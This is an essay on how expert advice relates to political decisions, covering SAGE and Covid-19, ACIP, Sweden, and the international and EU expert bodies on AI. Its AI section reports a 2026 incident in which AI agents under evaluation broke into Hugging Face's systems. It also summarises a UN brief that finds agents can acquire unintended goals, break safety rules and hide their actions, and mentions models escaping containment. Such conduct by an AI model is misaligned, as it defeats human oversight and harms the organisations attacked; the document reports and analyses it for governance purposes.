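Publishing the scientific and economic advice together would have shown voters what ministers knew before they acted, but not which choices ministers had made and which their advisers had already made for them. Officially, ministers make all the choices. Vallance told the inquiry that "science advisers advise and ministers decide". Michie, Ball, Wilsdon and colleagues (2022) attribute this formula to Margaret Thatcher in *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19*. The Government Office for Science added in its closing submission that neither SAGE nor the Government Chief Scientific Adviser should tell decision-makers what to do.

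Which ministers decide is less obvious. Thomas (2023), in *Expert Report for the UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry*, explains that formal powers belong to the cabinet and individual secretaries of state, but in practice the prime minister makes the final decisions. Voters can remove any of these politicians but not their scientific advisers. Leaving decisions to ministers also protects the advisers, who can report unwelcome results without having to defend a policy.

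### The case against a clean line

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, asked in *The Honest Broker* (2007) when this division of labour works. He imagined a group of people who learn that a tornado may be coming. They all want to survive, so they know what to do once somebody tells them where it is heading. If they were debating whether to allow abortion in their town, no amount of information would settle the matter, because they want different things.

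Pielke described four roles that a scientist can take:

- A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves other people to find a use for them.
- A science arbiter answers factual questions from a decision-maker.
- An issue advocate argues for one course of action.
- An honest broker sets out the range of options and what each would involve, then leaves the choice to others.

Officially, SAGE is mostly an arbiter. Pielke worried most about scientists who claim to be arbiters but select evidence to favour one policy.

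Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and government at Harvard, studied the committees that advise American regulators for her book *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She found that scientists and officials negotiated over which issues counted as science and which as policy. Experts gain authority over anything that people agree to call scientific, so both groups have an interest in where the line is drawn.

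In May 2020, British newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings had driven his family to County Durham during the lockdown. When journalists asked Whitty and Vallance about it at a press conference, Johnson stopped them from answering because he considered the question political. Two days later, a journalist asked Jonathan Van-Tam a similar question, and he replied that the rules applied to everyone.

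The argument that Pielke and Jasanoff's work supports can be set out in six steps:

1. The official rule describes what happens only if advisers can do their part without judging what matters most.
2. Somebody has to choose the question. Asking how to keep intensive care within its capacity treats some level of infection as acceptable, while asking how to make infections fall does not.
3. Somebody has to choose which options to analyse. A minister cannot properly compare an option that nobody has modelled.
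4. Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough to report a finding, which depends partly on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Advisers make some of these choices, often without instructions.
6. Advisers therefore bring values into policy even when they recommend nothing.

The claim about evidence is the oldest part of this argument and the most disputed. The philosopher Richard Rudner made it in 1953. Suppose a precaution costs *C*, would prevent harm worth *H* if it worked, and has a probability *p* of working. A government that cares only about the expected result should adopt it when

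*p* > *C*/*H*.

If a precaution costs a tenth of the harm it might prevent, a chance of success above 10 per cent is enough to justify it. An adviser who waits for 95 per cent certainty before reporting that it works is applying a standard better suited to a journal article than to an epidemic. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. In this case, they could report the probability that the precaution will work and leave others to weigh its cost against the harm.

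Jeffrey's reply is good practical advice and another reason to put confidence ratings in minutes. But a modeller makes dozens of smaller choices in arriving at *p*, such as which hospital's data to trust, and cannot give a minister a probability for each. Keeping values out of the choice of questions and options is even harder, because data alone cannot determine what a government should try to achieve.

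The argument is therefore largely right about how advisers work, though advising and deciding are still different. Parliament can question a minister who signs a regulation, but usually not a modeller who left an option out of a spreadsheet. The rule is sound on who should answer for a policy, but people often use it as if it also described who shaped the policy.

Michie and colleagues argue that advisers owe a duty to the public as well as to ministers, and should at least state when a policy departs from the advice. They list occasions when the chief advisers made no public correction, such as when a cabinet minister claimed that people with a "convivial fraternal spirit" did not need masks among themselves. Correcting that claim was well within a scientist's job. They also mention the parties in Downing Street, but it is less clear that a chief scientific adviser should have condemned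 those, because an adviser who often criticises the prime minister in public may soon lose the chance to do so in private.

### Guessing what ministers would accept

In early March 2020 SAGE's modellers gave little attention to lockdown, which the government adopted on 23 March. John Edmunds told the inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model it in detail because he was not sure that "such radical measures were politically acceptable". The modellers knew about the option, because China had locked down Wuhan in January and Italy locked down nationally on 9 March.

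They had some reason for their guess. When ministers launched the government's action plan in early March, they said most people should go about their business as usual. According to Michie and colleagues, Edmunds later said that politicians had devised the plan and "our job was to make it work". But under the options ministers had given them, the modellers found no plausible scenario with fewer than 100,000 deaths.

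Hallett found that SAGE's sub-groups could generate their own work and that SPI-M-O often did. Michie and colleagues therefore overstate the restriction when they write that the government did not allow SAGE's experts to address questions it had not asked. Scotland's advisory group also gave uncommissioned advice on eight occasions, though its chair estimated that about 80 per cent of its advice answered government requests.

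The modellers could have studied lockdown sooner, but they spent their limited time on measures they thought ministers would consider. Deciding what ministers would consider was a political judgement, and the modellers were badly placed to make it. Ministers could not correct the judgement because they did not know the modellers had made it. The fault was still mainly the government's, since one clear sentence about its aims would have removed the need to guess.

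Wales had a similar difficulty. At his first meeting of the Welsh advisory group, Robert Hoyle, the head of science in the Welsh Government's science office, asked what the strategy was. He gathered that it was essentially to reduce harm, and he told the inquiry that the strategy never became clearer. Almost any policy can be defended as reducing some harm, so such an aim doesn't help modellers choose what to study.

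From December 2020, the head of the Covid-19 Taskforce attended meetings of SAGE and SPI-M-O, and Edmunds found that this gave modellers a better idea of which policies were conceivable. But scientists who know what ministers favour may stop studying anything else. Before England lifted its remaining restrictions in July 2021, SPI-M-O projected what would happen next. Michie and colleagues complain that it did not also project what would happen if the restrictions stayed, apparently because nobody had asked it to. Without that comparison, ministers could not tell how many of the expected infections would result from their decision.

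### Behavioural fatigue and the aides at SAGE

The belief that people would soon tire of restrictions influenced the timing of policy in March 2020, but it is still hard to say who was responsible for that belief. Whitty had publicly warned about fatigue, but members of SPI-B, SAGE's behavioural group, said the idea of "behavioural fatigue" had not come from them. On 16 March more than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence.

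Hallett traces part of the confusion to how the government organised behavioural advice. Officials had removed communications from SPI-B's remit, and the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had their own behavioural teams. She found that this fragmented the work and left nobody clearly accountable for advice such as the claim about fatigue. Ministers may have heard a plausible remark several times from different people and taken it for an established finding. If the claim had come with a named author and a one-page summary of the evidence, SPI-B could have challenged it before it affected policy.

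Political aides also attended SAGE meetings. Ben Warner, a data scientist who advised Johnson, began attending on 20 February 2020 and came often. Cummings attended four meetings in March and April. Vallance, who chaired SAGE, had invited both as observers.

There are good reasons to have aides at advisory meetings. An aide who has heard modellers argue for an hour knows much more about the uncertainty than one who has only read the agreed minutes, and can tell the scientists what the prime minister has misunderstood. But a scientist may hesitate to call a policy hopeless in front of the prime minister's chief adviser.

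In April 2020 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Cummings had done more than observe the meeting of 18 March and had pressed scientists there to support faster action, including closing pubs. Downing Street rejected the account. If it was accurate, Cummings was pushing for the policy that most later critics think came too late. But an aide could also use that influence to push scientists away from a lockdown, and readers of the minutes would not know about the pressure in either case.

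Little information came back from ministers to the scientists. Edmunds said that Vallance and Whitty were scrupulous about not telling SAGE what ministers had discussed. This kept some political pressure out of the meetings but also left the scientists ignorant of the government's aims. James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". His co-chair, Lucy Yardley, mostly had to guess which decisions it had affected.

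Hallett wants officials to give advisers regular feedback, and the UK government has proposed this in its response to her first report. After each decision, officials could send advisers a short note on which advice ministers used and which they set aside. Scientists would then learn what they need to know without aides getting another chance to influence them in a meeting.

### "Following the science"

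The UK government held 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Ministers used the phrase "following the science", or a variation of it, at 15 of them.

Hallett records two objections to the phrase "following the science". It suggested that science alone determined the policy, although ministers were also weighing jobs, schooling and what the police could enforce. It also implied that scientists had a single settled view. People who believed this could easily mistake a change of policy for incompetence when SAGE had in fact received better data.

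Thomas told the inquiry that the phrase was "very damaging" because it undermined the accountability of ministers, who had used it as a shield. The staging of the press conferences made this worse. As Angela McLean pointed out, scientists stood beside the politicians but nobody represented the other sources of evidence, so viewers never saw a Treasury economist explain what a restriction would cost.

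Some ministers defended the idea of following the science. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, said politicians had taken the scientists' information as advice and then made the decision themselves. Arlene Foster, the first minister, called following the science a "comfort blanket" for society that reassured people the government was acting rationally. Swann was right about the procedure, and frightened people may well have needed reassurance. But ministers can reassure people by saying they have listened to scientists, without implying that the scientists left them no choice.

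Johnson told the inquiry that he had seen the limits of the phrase after talking to Whitty on 28 February, before most of the press conferences. He said he had realised that many of the coming decisions would involve moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could resolve, but his government continued to use the phrase.

Hallett thinks the slogan may have contributed to the abuse of scientists. That is plausible, because people who believe that scientists imposed a lockdown will blame them for it. But nobody has measured the effect, and scientists in countries with other slogans also received threats.

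She suggests "informed by the science" as a better phrase, but accepts that it still leaves out the competing considerations. Mark Drakeford preferred similar wording in Wales. Nicola Sturgeon did better on 23 April 2020, when she told Scots that the science would never be exact and that her government would also have to make careful judgements. A minister could go further and state the judgement, for example that schools would reopen before pubs because the government cared more about children's education.

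### Restaurants in August, a lockdown refused in September

Eat Out to Help Out was a government subsidy for restaurant meals. It paid half the cost of food and soft drinks, up to £10 a person, on Mondays to Wednesdays from 3 to 31 August 2020. The BBC reported that Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, suggested the scheme and Johnson agreed to it. Vallance told the inquiry that he had not seen it before the announcement.

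Triggle, the BBC's health correspondent, reports that the inquiry heard that Whitty called the scheme "eat out to help out the virus" and that Vallance thought it highly likely to have increased deaths. Sunak replied that it had prevented devastating job losses and had not caused the second wave. He also argued that the advisers had almost a month to raise concerns between the scheme's announcement and its start.

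Thiemo Fetzer, an economist at the University of Warwick, estimated the effect by comparing areas where more and fewer people used the scheme. He attributed 8 to 17 per cent of newly detected infection clusters that summer to the scheme. Infections were also lower where it had rained at mealtimes, which is useful evidence because rain keeps people away from restaurants for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. If Fetzer's estimate is roughly right, the scheme made the second wave worse, but Sunak was right that most of it had other causes.

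Ministers were entitled to accept more infections in return for saving restaurants, but they failed to ask first how many to expect. The rule that advisers advise and ministers decide does not require ministers to ask. An adviser who learns of a policy from a press release can object only by asking the government to reverse a public promise.

The dispute over a "circuit breaker" was different, because ministers did have scientific advice. On 21 September SAGE gave them a shortlist of five measures to consider for immediate introduction:

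- a short lockdown, or circuit breaker
- advice to work from home wherever possible
- a ban on visiting other households indoors
- the closure of bars, restaurants, indoor gyms and services such as hairdressers
- online teaching at universities and colleges unless face-to-face teaching was essential

The next day the government rejected the circuit breaker and told people to work from home if they could. It also ordered pubs and restaurants to close at 10 p.m., a measure that was not on the shortlist.

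Hallett said in her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* that a circuit breaker might have been effective, and she called the repetition of earlier failings that autumn "inexcusable". Her criticism is fair as a judgement on the outcome, since England began a longer lockdown on 5 November. But ministers broke no rule about advice when they refused one. SAGE had described the likely effect on infections, and ministers gave more weight to the economy, as they were entitled to do, though that leaves open whether they had good evidence about it.

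### The missing economics

The UK had no economic equivalent of SAGE. Johnson relied on the Treasury, which from June 2020 briefed him on the economy every three or four weeks. Before the September decision, officials advised the chancellor to "push back strongly" against the circuit breaker, which they expected to do severe economic damage. They gave no analysis of what would happen to the economy without it. By late October Johnson was asking for "SERIOUS" economic analysis.

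Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the inquiry that her department had estimated the effects of individual measures, such as how school closures affected parents' work. It had not estimated how a whole lockdown, or not having one, would affect jobs or output. She explained that nobody knew how people would behave, and that the Treasury thought it impossible to find a suitable comparison.

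The economic cost of a lockdown was hard to estimate, because frightened people would have stayed at home even without one. But some evidence was available by the spring of 2020. Asger Lau Andersen and colleagues compared bank customers' spending in Denmark, which had closed much of its economy, with spending in Sweden, which had not. Spending fell by about 29 per cent in Denmark and 25 per cent in Sweden, so most of the early loss seems to have come from the epidemic rather than the restrictions.

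Treasury officials could have used those figures, though not directly, to set out a plausible range for England in September, when people were less afraid and a circuit breaker would have lasted only two or three weeks. Their briefing instead compared a lockdown with an economy in which the virus did no further harm, which made any restriction look worse than it was.

Ben Warner thought the lack of economic modelling was the biggest gap in decision-making throughout the pandemic. The Treasury also had weak expertise with epidemic models. In January 2021 departments received a simplified "toy model" meant to teach officials how epidemics work. When the Treasury modified it, McLean wrote that she had no confidence in the Treasury's ability to do so. She had already found serious flaws in another Treasury model.

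Officials discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020. They dropped the idea because they believed the Treasury already had the necessary expertise, which Hallett found to be misplaced confidence. The Treasury has since conceded that it should have consulted outside experts more.

Scotland and Wales had better structures but did little more modelling. From April 2020 the Scottish Government considered four kinds of harm together: direct harm from the virus, other harm to health, harm to society and harm to the economy. Wales set up a socio-economic sub-group in July, though the group concentrated on the medium and long term. In Northern Ireland the economy department supplied analysis to the Executive without any formal advisory body. Its minister, Diane Dodds, said there was "no impartial counterbalance" to the medical advice, but was content with the business leaders and economists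 who advised her department.

### When an adviser's vote has legal force

In the United States, Congress has attached legal consequences to some of ACIP's advice. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, most private health plans must cover ACIP-recommended vaccines at no charge to the patient. The duty begins once the CDC's director adopts the recommendation. Insurers normally have at least a year to comply, but in March 2020 Congress cut this to 15 working days for COVID-19 vaccines.

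ACIP has a more direct power over vaccines for children. Under a 1993 law, the federal government buys vaccines for children who are uninsured, are on Medicaid (the public insurance programme for people on low incomes) or belong to certain other groups. About half of American children qualify. ACIP itself draws up the list of vaccines to be bought under this law, so its vote can commit the government to spending money.

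Insurers generally still have to pay for a vaccine if ACIP tells patients to decide individually with a doctor, but that legal duty ends if ACIP withdraws its recommendation. In September 2025, after Kennedy had replaced the committee, the insurers' trade association promised that its members would keep covering every vaccine on the existing list until the end of 2026.

ACIP is also more open than SAGE about the values in its advice. Since 2018 its members have used a written framework that covers a vaccine's benefits and harms, how much people value the outcome, the cost, and whether a vaccination programme would be practical. SAGE is supposed to leave most of these questions to ministers. ACIP's method is more realistic, given the effects of its votes, but it leaves more room for a director to disagree without disputing the science.

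In September 2021, VRBPAC rejected a proposal to offer Pfizer-BioNTech boosters to everyone aged 16 and over, but its members agreed in an informal poll that people at high risk of exposure through their work should be eligible. The FDA included such workers in its authorisation on 22 September. ACIP voted on boosters for four groups the next day.

| Group | ACIP's vote | CDC director's decision |
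|---|---|---|
| People aged 65 and over, and residents of long-term care homes | 15 to 0 in favour | Should have a booster |
| People aged 50 to 64 with certain medical conditions | 13 to 2 in favour | Should have a booster |
| People aged 18 to 49 with certain medical conditions | 9 to 6 in favour | May have a booster |
| People aged 18 to 64 at risk through their work or where they live | 9 to 6 against | May have a booster |

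Walensky, the CDC director, departed from ACIP only on its last vote. Both committees had seen much the same data. Some ACIP members who voted no thought the group was too broad. Two doses still protected most healthy workers well against severe illness. The case for boosters was stronger if the aim was also to prevent mild infections, which could keep nurses at home when hospitals were short of staff. Trials could not settle whether the country should aim to prevent mild infections as well as severe illness.

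Walensky called the decision a scientific close call and said it had been hers to make. By the official theory, the system worked as it should, because an official whom the president could dismiss chose differently from her advisers under her own name and explained her choice the same day. Critics can fairly object that the White House had put pressure on both committees and on her by announcing a start date earlier.

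### Sweden lets the experts lead

In Sweden, the Public Health Agency, a permanent government body of experts, led Covid-19 policy in 2020. It drew up the national recommendations, and its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, explained them at regular press conferences. Swedish ministers may not direct how an agency handles an individual case, and by custom they leave many other decisions to the agencies as well.

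The agency relied mainly on voluntary advice. It asked Swedes to stay at home if ill, keep their distance and work from home if they could. Primary schools stayed open. The government banned gatherings of more than 500 people in March 2020 and lowered the limit to 50 later that month, both times after the agency had proposed it.

These policies involved large value judgements. Keeping primary schools open protected children's education at some risk to teachers and grandparents. The agency could defensibly weigh these trade-offs because its remit covers all of public health, including the harm that isolation does. But Tegnell was not elected. In April 2020, 22 researchers wrote in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that the agency had failed and that elected politicians should step in.

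By the end of June 2020, Sweden had recorded more than ten times as many Covid-19 deaths per head as Norway. Over the whole pandemic, however, its excess mortality was among the lowest in Europe. Opponents and admirers of the Swedish policy can each cite one of these figures, but neither helps much in judging whether experts should lead, since an elected government could have chosen the same measures.

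Sweden's official Corona Commission, which reported in February 2022, thought the emphasis on voluntary measures was broadly right but that stronger action should have come in February and March 2020. It also criticised the government for depending too heavily on one agency, for whose assessments the director-general alone was ultimately responsible. The constitution did not prevent ministers from seeking other opinions or taking the lead themselves.

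Britain and Sweden therefore had opposite formal arrangements but a similar weakness. British ministers claimed to be following scientists who were themselves trying to guess what ministers wanted. Swedish ministers did follow their experts, so for months voters could not hold the people making the decisions responsible at an election.

### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is for ministers to state their objectives. They may resist, because an objective such as keeping intensive care within its capacity implies that some deaths are acceptable, and no politician wants to announce a number. They may also not know what they want until they have seen the consequences. Advisers can work without a stated objective by analysing two or three possible ones side by side. In early March 2020 that would have meant modelling both how to slow the epidemic and how to shrink it, and modelling how to shrink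 it would have led SPI-M-O to study lockdown, whatever it thought of the politics.

Hallett also recommends that advisory bodies give ministers a list of options. Whoever writes the list has some power over the choice, although she insists that this is not policy-making. A drafter can make a favoured option look moderate by placing it between two extreme ones. Pielke thought a committee with varied views was better suited to the honest broker's role than any individual. It would also help if every list included what happens if nothing changes, which was missing in July 2021, and at least one measure that officials expect ministers to refuse, which was missing in early March 2020.

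Parallel economic advice is harder to arrange. Hallett wants the Treasury to be ready to model the economy both with and without restrictions, and to use outside experts where it lacks the skills. She would also like the government to develop a single model combining the epidemic and the economy, which Lombardelli thought unworkable. Even if such a model can be built, its builders must put a monetary value on a death and on a lost month of school to produce one total. The Treasury could have used its guidance at the time, which valued a year of life in good health at £60,000, but ministers might never notice how much the total depended on that figure. Separate estimates of deaths, jobs and schooling on one page would let ministers see the trade-off.

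Michie and colleagues suggest two economic bodies as models of independence. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates, and the Office for Budget Responsibility publishes forecasts that the chancellor does not control. The committee is a poor model for a pandemic. It can decide for itself because the government gives it one numerical inflation target and a small set of tools, whereas in an epidemic someone must choose between many aims. The Office for Budget Responsibility is closer to what SAGE needs, because it publishes its own judgement and leaves taxes and spending to ministers.

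The Cabinet Office has adopted some of the structures needed for these changes. Under its default plan for a future pandemic, one cabinet committee would set strategy and another would run operations, while a taskforce would bring together data and analysis. The government's updated crisis manual, the *Amber Book*, also provides for technical advice on social and economic matters. The strategy committee is an obvious place to settle objectives, but the plan as the Cabinet Office describes it does not require ministers to tell their advisers what those objectives are.

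It also does not oblige ministers to publish reasons for their decisions, though this would do most to show where advice ended. A page would be enough for each major decision, setting out the options ministers considered, the expected effects on health and the economy, and why they chose one option over the others. In a week like that of 16 March 2020, the page might have to follow the decision by a few days. Some reasons would be evasive, especially where ministers had compromised with each other, but a requirement to list the advisers they had consulted would be hard to evade. Under that requirement, the Treasury would have had to either consult an epidemiologist about subsidising restaurant meals in July 2020 or disclose that it had not.

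## The expert bodies on AI that already exist

Since 2023, governments and international organisations have created several standing expert bodies on advanced AI. The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel assess published evidence and issue findings about once a year. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test AI models. The European Union's scientific panel advises the officials who enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and can formally warn them about a dangerous model.

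These bodies had a real incident to consider in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts with little human supervision. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and its rival Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

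### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. According to the UK government's notice on the report, an interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. A second followed in February 2026.

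More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The UN, the EU, the OECD and 29 countries each nominated a representative to a panel that advises the chair, but the experts had full discretion over the content, according to the report. Governments can therefore comment on a draft but cannot veto any of it. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Reviewers of the AI report have included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, who know things about their companies' models that outsiders do not.

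A yearly report was too slow to keep up with AI, so the team began issuing shorter "key updates" between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and the risks they might bring. Another, in November, covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk. Neither the reports nor the updates recommend policies, and no government has to reply to them.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve three-year terms and assess existing research. They must write one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and they may add thematic briefs when they think it necessary. Their remit excludes military AI.

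An open call for members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, the Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* also mentions an objection that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate.

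The resolution contains no procedure for removing a member. That should make it harder for one politician to replace the panel as Kennedy replaced ACIP, though it also leaves unclear what would happen to a member who hid a conflict of interest. The panel itself is less secure than its members, because it relies on voluntary donations and the General Assembly can decide whether to continue its terms of reference at a review due in 2027.

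The panel has worked quickly for an international body. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, compares this with the IPCC, whose assessments take six to seven years. Governments agreed the resolution without settling how the panel should work, so its members had to devise their own rules while writing the report.

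Even a yearly report may be badly out of date by the time the next one appears. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study finding that the length of software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At those rates, the tasks become roughly three to ten times longer in a year. The panel's next annual report is for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

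The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's thematic briefs are meant to cover the time between its reports. The panel released the first on 21 September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and published it unedited so that it would be ready for world leaders gathering in New York. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's findings. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, and the panel found all three in the break-in.

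The brief gives two explanations for the incident. The more immediate one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that the way companies now train agents can give them unintended goals, leading them to break safety rules they understand and to hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

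A government choosing how to respond in July would have needed this analysis within days, so the brief was more useful to those deciding in the autumn how to regulate agents. Oweke also points out that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, which is a reasonable trade-off for speed if readers know about it.

### What the UN panel's members disclose

The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and to keep the information up to date once appointed. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. But the preliminary report included no individual declarations, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). The report names the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network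 Fund) but doesn't give the amounts or any conditions.

Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* names two of them, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. These members can tell the others how companies build and test their systems, but they are also assessing their employers or their employers' competitors.

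In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not show that the panel's findings were wrong, and its brief was hardly favourable to OpenAI. Published declarations of interest would let readers judge for themselves.

Bias may be more likely in the choice of topics. Tucker and colleagues complain that the preliminary report covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced models much more than the harm that existing systems do. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members, though they do not doubt the members' integrity. The panel could answer the criticism by explaining how it chose its priorities.

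The panel's treatment of disagreement resembles SAGE's. The panel is supposed to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but the preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to state how it handles minority views and what level of agreement it counts as consensus. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not criticizing it as an opponent.

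Membership of these bodies also overlaps. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's panel. Maksym Andriushchenko, another member of the EU panel, co-wrote the Safety Report's first key update. Some overlap is unavoidable in a small field, but a minister who hears the same conclusion from all three should not treat it as three independent opinions.

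### The EU's scientific panel

The EU panel has a narrower task than the UN panel and more influence over companies. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The panel recommended Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

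*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets stricter conflict-of-interest rules than the UN's. Members may not work for a company that provides AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission publishes their declarations of interest. It can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality and replace them from a reserve list of qualified applicants. SAGE could use its register of experts to find replacements in an emergency.

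Dismissal therefore requires a stated ground, unlike at ACIP, but the Commission can decline to renew a critic after two years. The AI Office also helps run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure, so officials have considerable control over the experts who may need to warn them.

The panel cannot demand anything from a company directly. If members need information for a task, the expert leading it, called the rapporteur, must get the support of 20 members, a third of the panel. The rapporteur must then show the AI Office that the task cannot be done without the information. The office has two weeks to decide. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. If it agrees, the Commission can send the company a formal request, and only the rapporteur and the contributors working on the task may see the reply.

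### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning about a general-purpose AI model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains the legal grounds, and the Commission's regulation sets out the procedure:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert. They can do so at any time, without a request from the AI Office.
2. They identify a ground. One is a reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The other is that it meets the AI Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets them if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact.
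3. They write down the facts, their reasons and the provider's contact details.
4. A simple majority of all members, at least 31 of the 60, must vote for the alert.
5. The panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure online system.
6. The office has two weeks to assess it. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it.
7. The office either closes the alert or uses its powers. It can seek documents from the provider, evaluate the model, or request measures to reduce the risk. Before acting, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states.
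8. If the office acts, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission.

An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk. The provider then has to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

This is the closest any of the AI bodies comes to a right to an answer. No minister had to respond to a SAGE warning within two weeks. But the regulation does not require the AI Office to explain why it has closed an alert, although the office must give reasons for refusing a request for information. A published explanation, with trade secrets removed, would let outsiders see whether the office had taken a warning seriously.

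Another weakness is that members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are apparently not paid for it. The regulation provides fees for rapporteurs and contributors on tasks that the AI Office has requested, and an unwelcome warning is the work that officials are least likely to request.

The AI Act's scientific panel had sent no publicly known qualified alert by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the panel's discussions on 23 November, does not mention one. The panel could have sent one confidentially, but it had less need to because the AI Office had already started to use its powers.

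The panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, nearly three months after the Hugging Face break-in. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

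The AI Act may not cover all these incidents. Euronews asked whether it applies to models that escape from a testing environment. The same question could arise with a qualified alert, since a developer's most dangerous model may be one it has not yet released.

### Institutes that test models

The evidence panels depend on other people's measurements, whereas a testing institute can produce its own evidence. Tucker and colleagues criticised the UN panel for relying heavily on companies' figures while warning that companies often assess their own models.

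The UK government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff examine whether models could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and how easily users can get round a model's safeguards. Developers give the institute access to models by agreement, sometimes before release. The government stated in its founding paper that the institute was not a regulator.

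The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. It too began as an AI Safety Institute, but in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards national security, standards and the assessment of foreign AI systems. It works with American developers through voluntary agreements.

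In November 2024 the two institutes published results from a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, done before the model's release. In September 2025 the American institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It could evaluate them without the company's help because anyone can download the models.

The people who run these institutes are government employees under ordinary civil service or federal ethics rules. That gives them more protection from sudden dismissal than SAGE's participants have. But ministers and department heads still set the institutes' priorities, as the two name changes show. Their staff's main conflict of interest is past or future employment in the industry. For example, the UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research.

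An institute may have no power over companies but belong to a department that has a great deal. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. Tucker and colleagues object that officials imposed and lifted the suspension at their own discretion, without any statutory process. The decision would have been easier to judge if the department had been required to publish technical advice from its testing institute.

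### SAGE and an AI emergency

SAGE has no published plan for an AI emergency, and there is no public record of an exercise for one. The government may have done such work in secret, as with SAGE's meetings on the Salisbury poisonings.

COBR could still activate SAGE. The current guidance applies to any kind of emergency, and the secretariat could invite staff from the AI Security Institute, who already test the most advanced models. It could also form a sub-group from the institute's own experts. There seems to be no agreed arrangement for who would call them, which outside experts would join, or how companies would supply confidential information to the meeting.

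Conflicts of interest would make it awkward to choose outside experts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, declared no relevant interests at SAGE during COVID-19, but he would have an obvious one in an AI emergency. SAGE might still need to question people from the company whose model had caused the problem. It could hear them as witnesses and then ask them to leave before participants agreed their advice.

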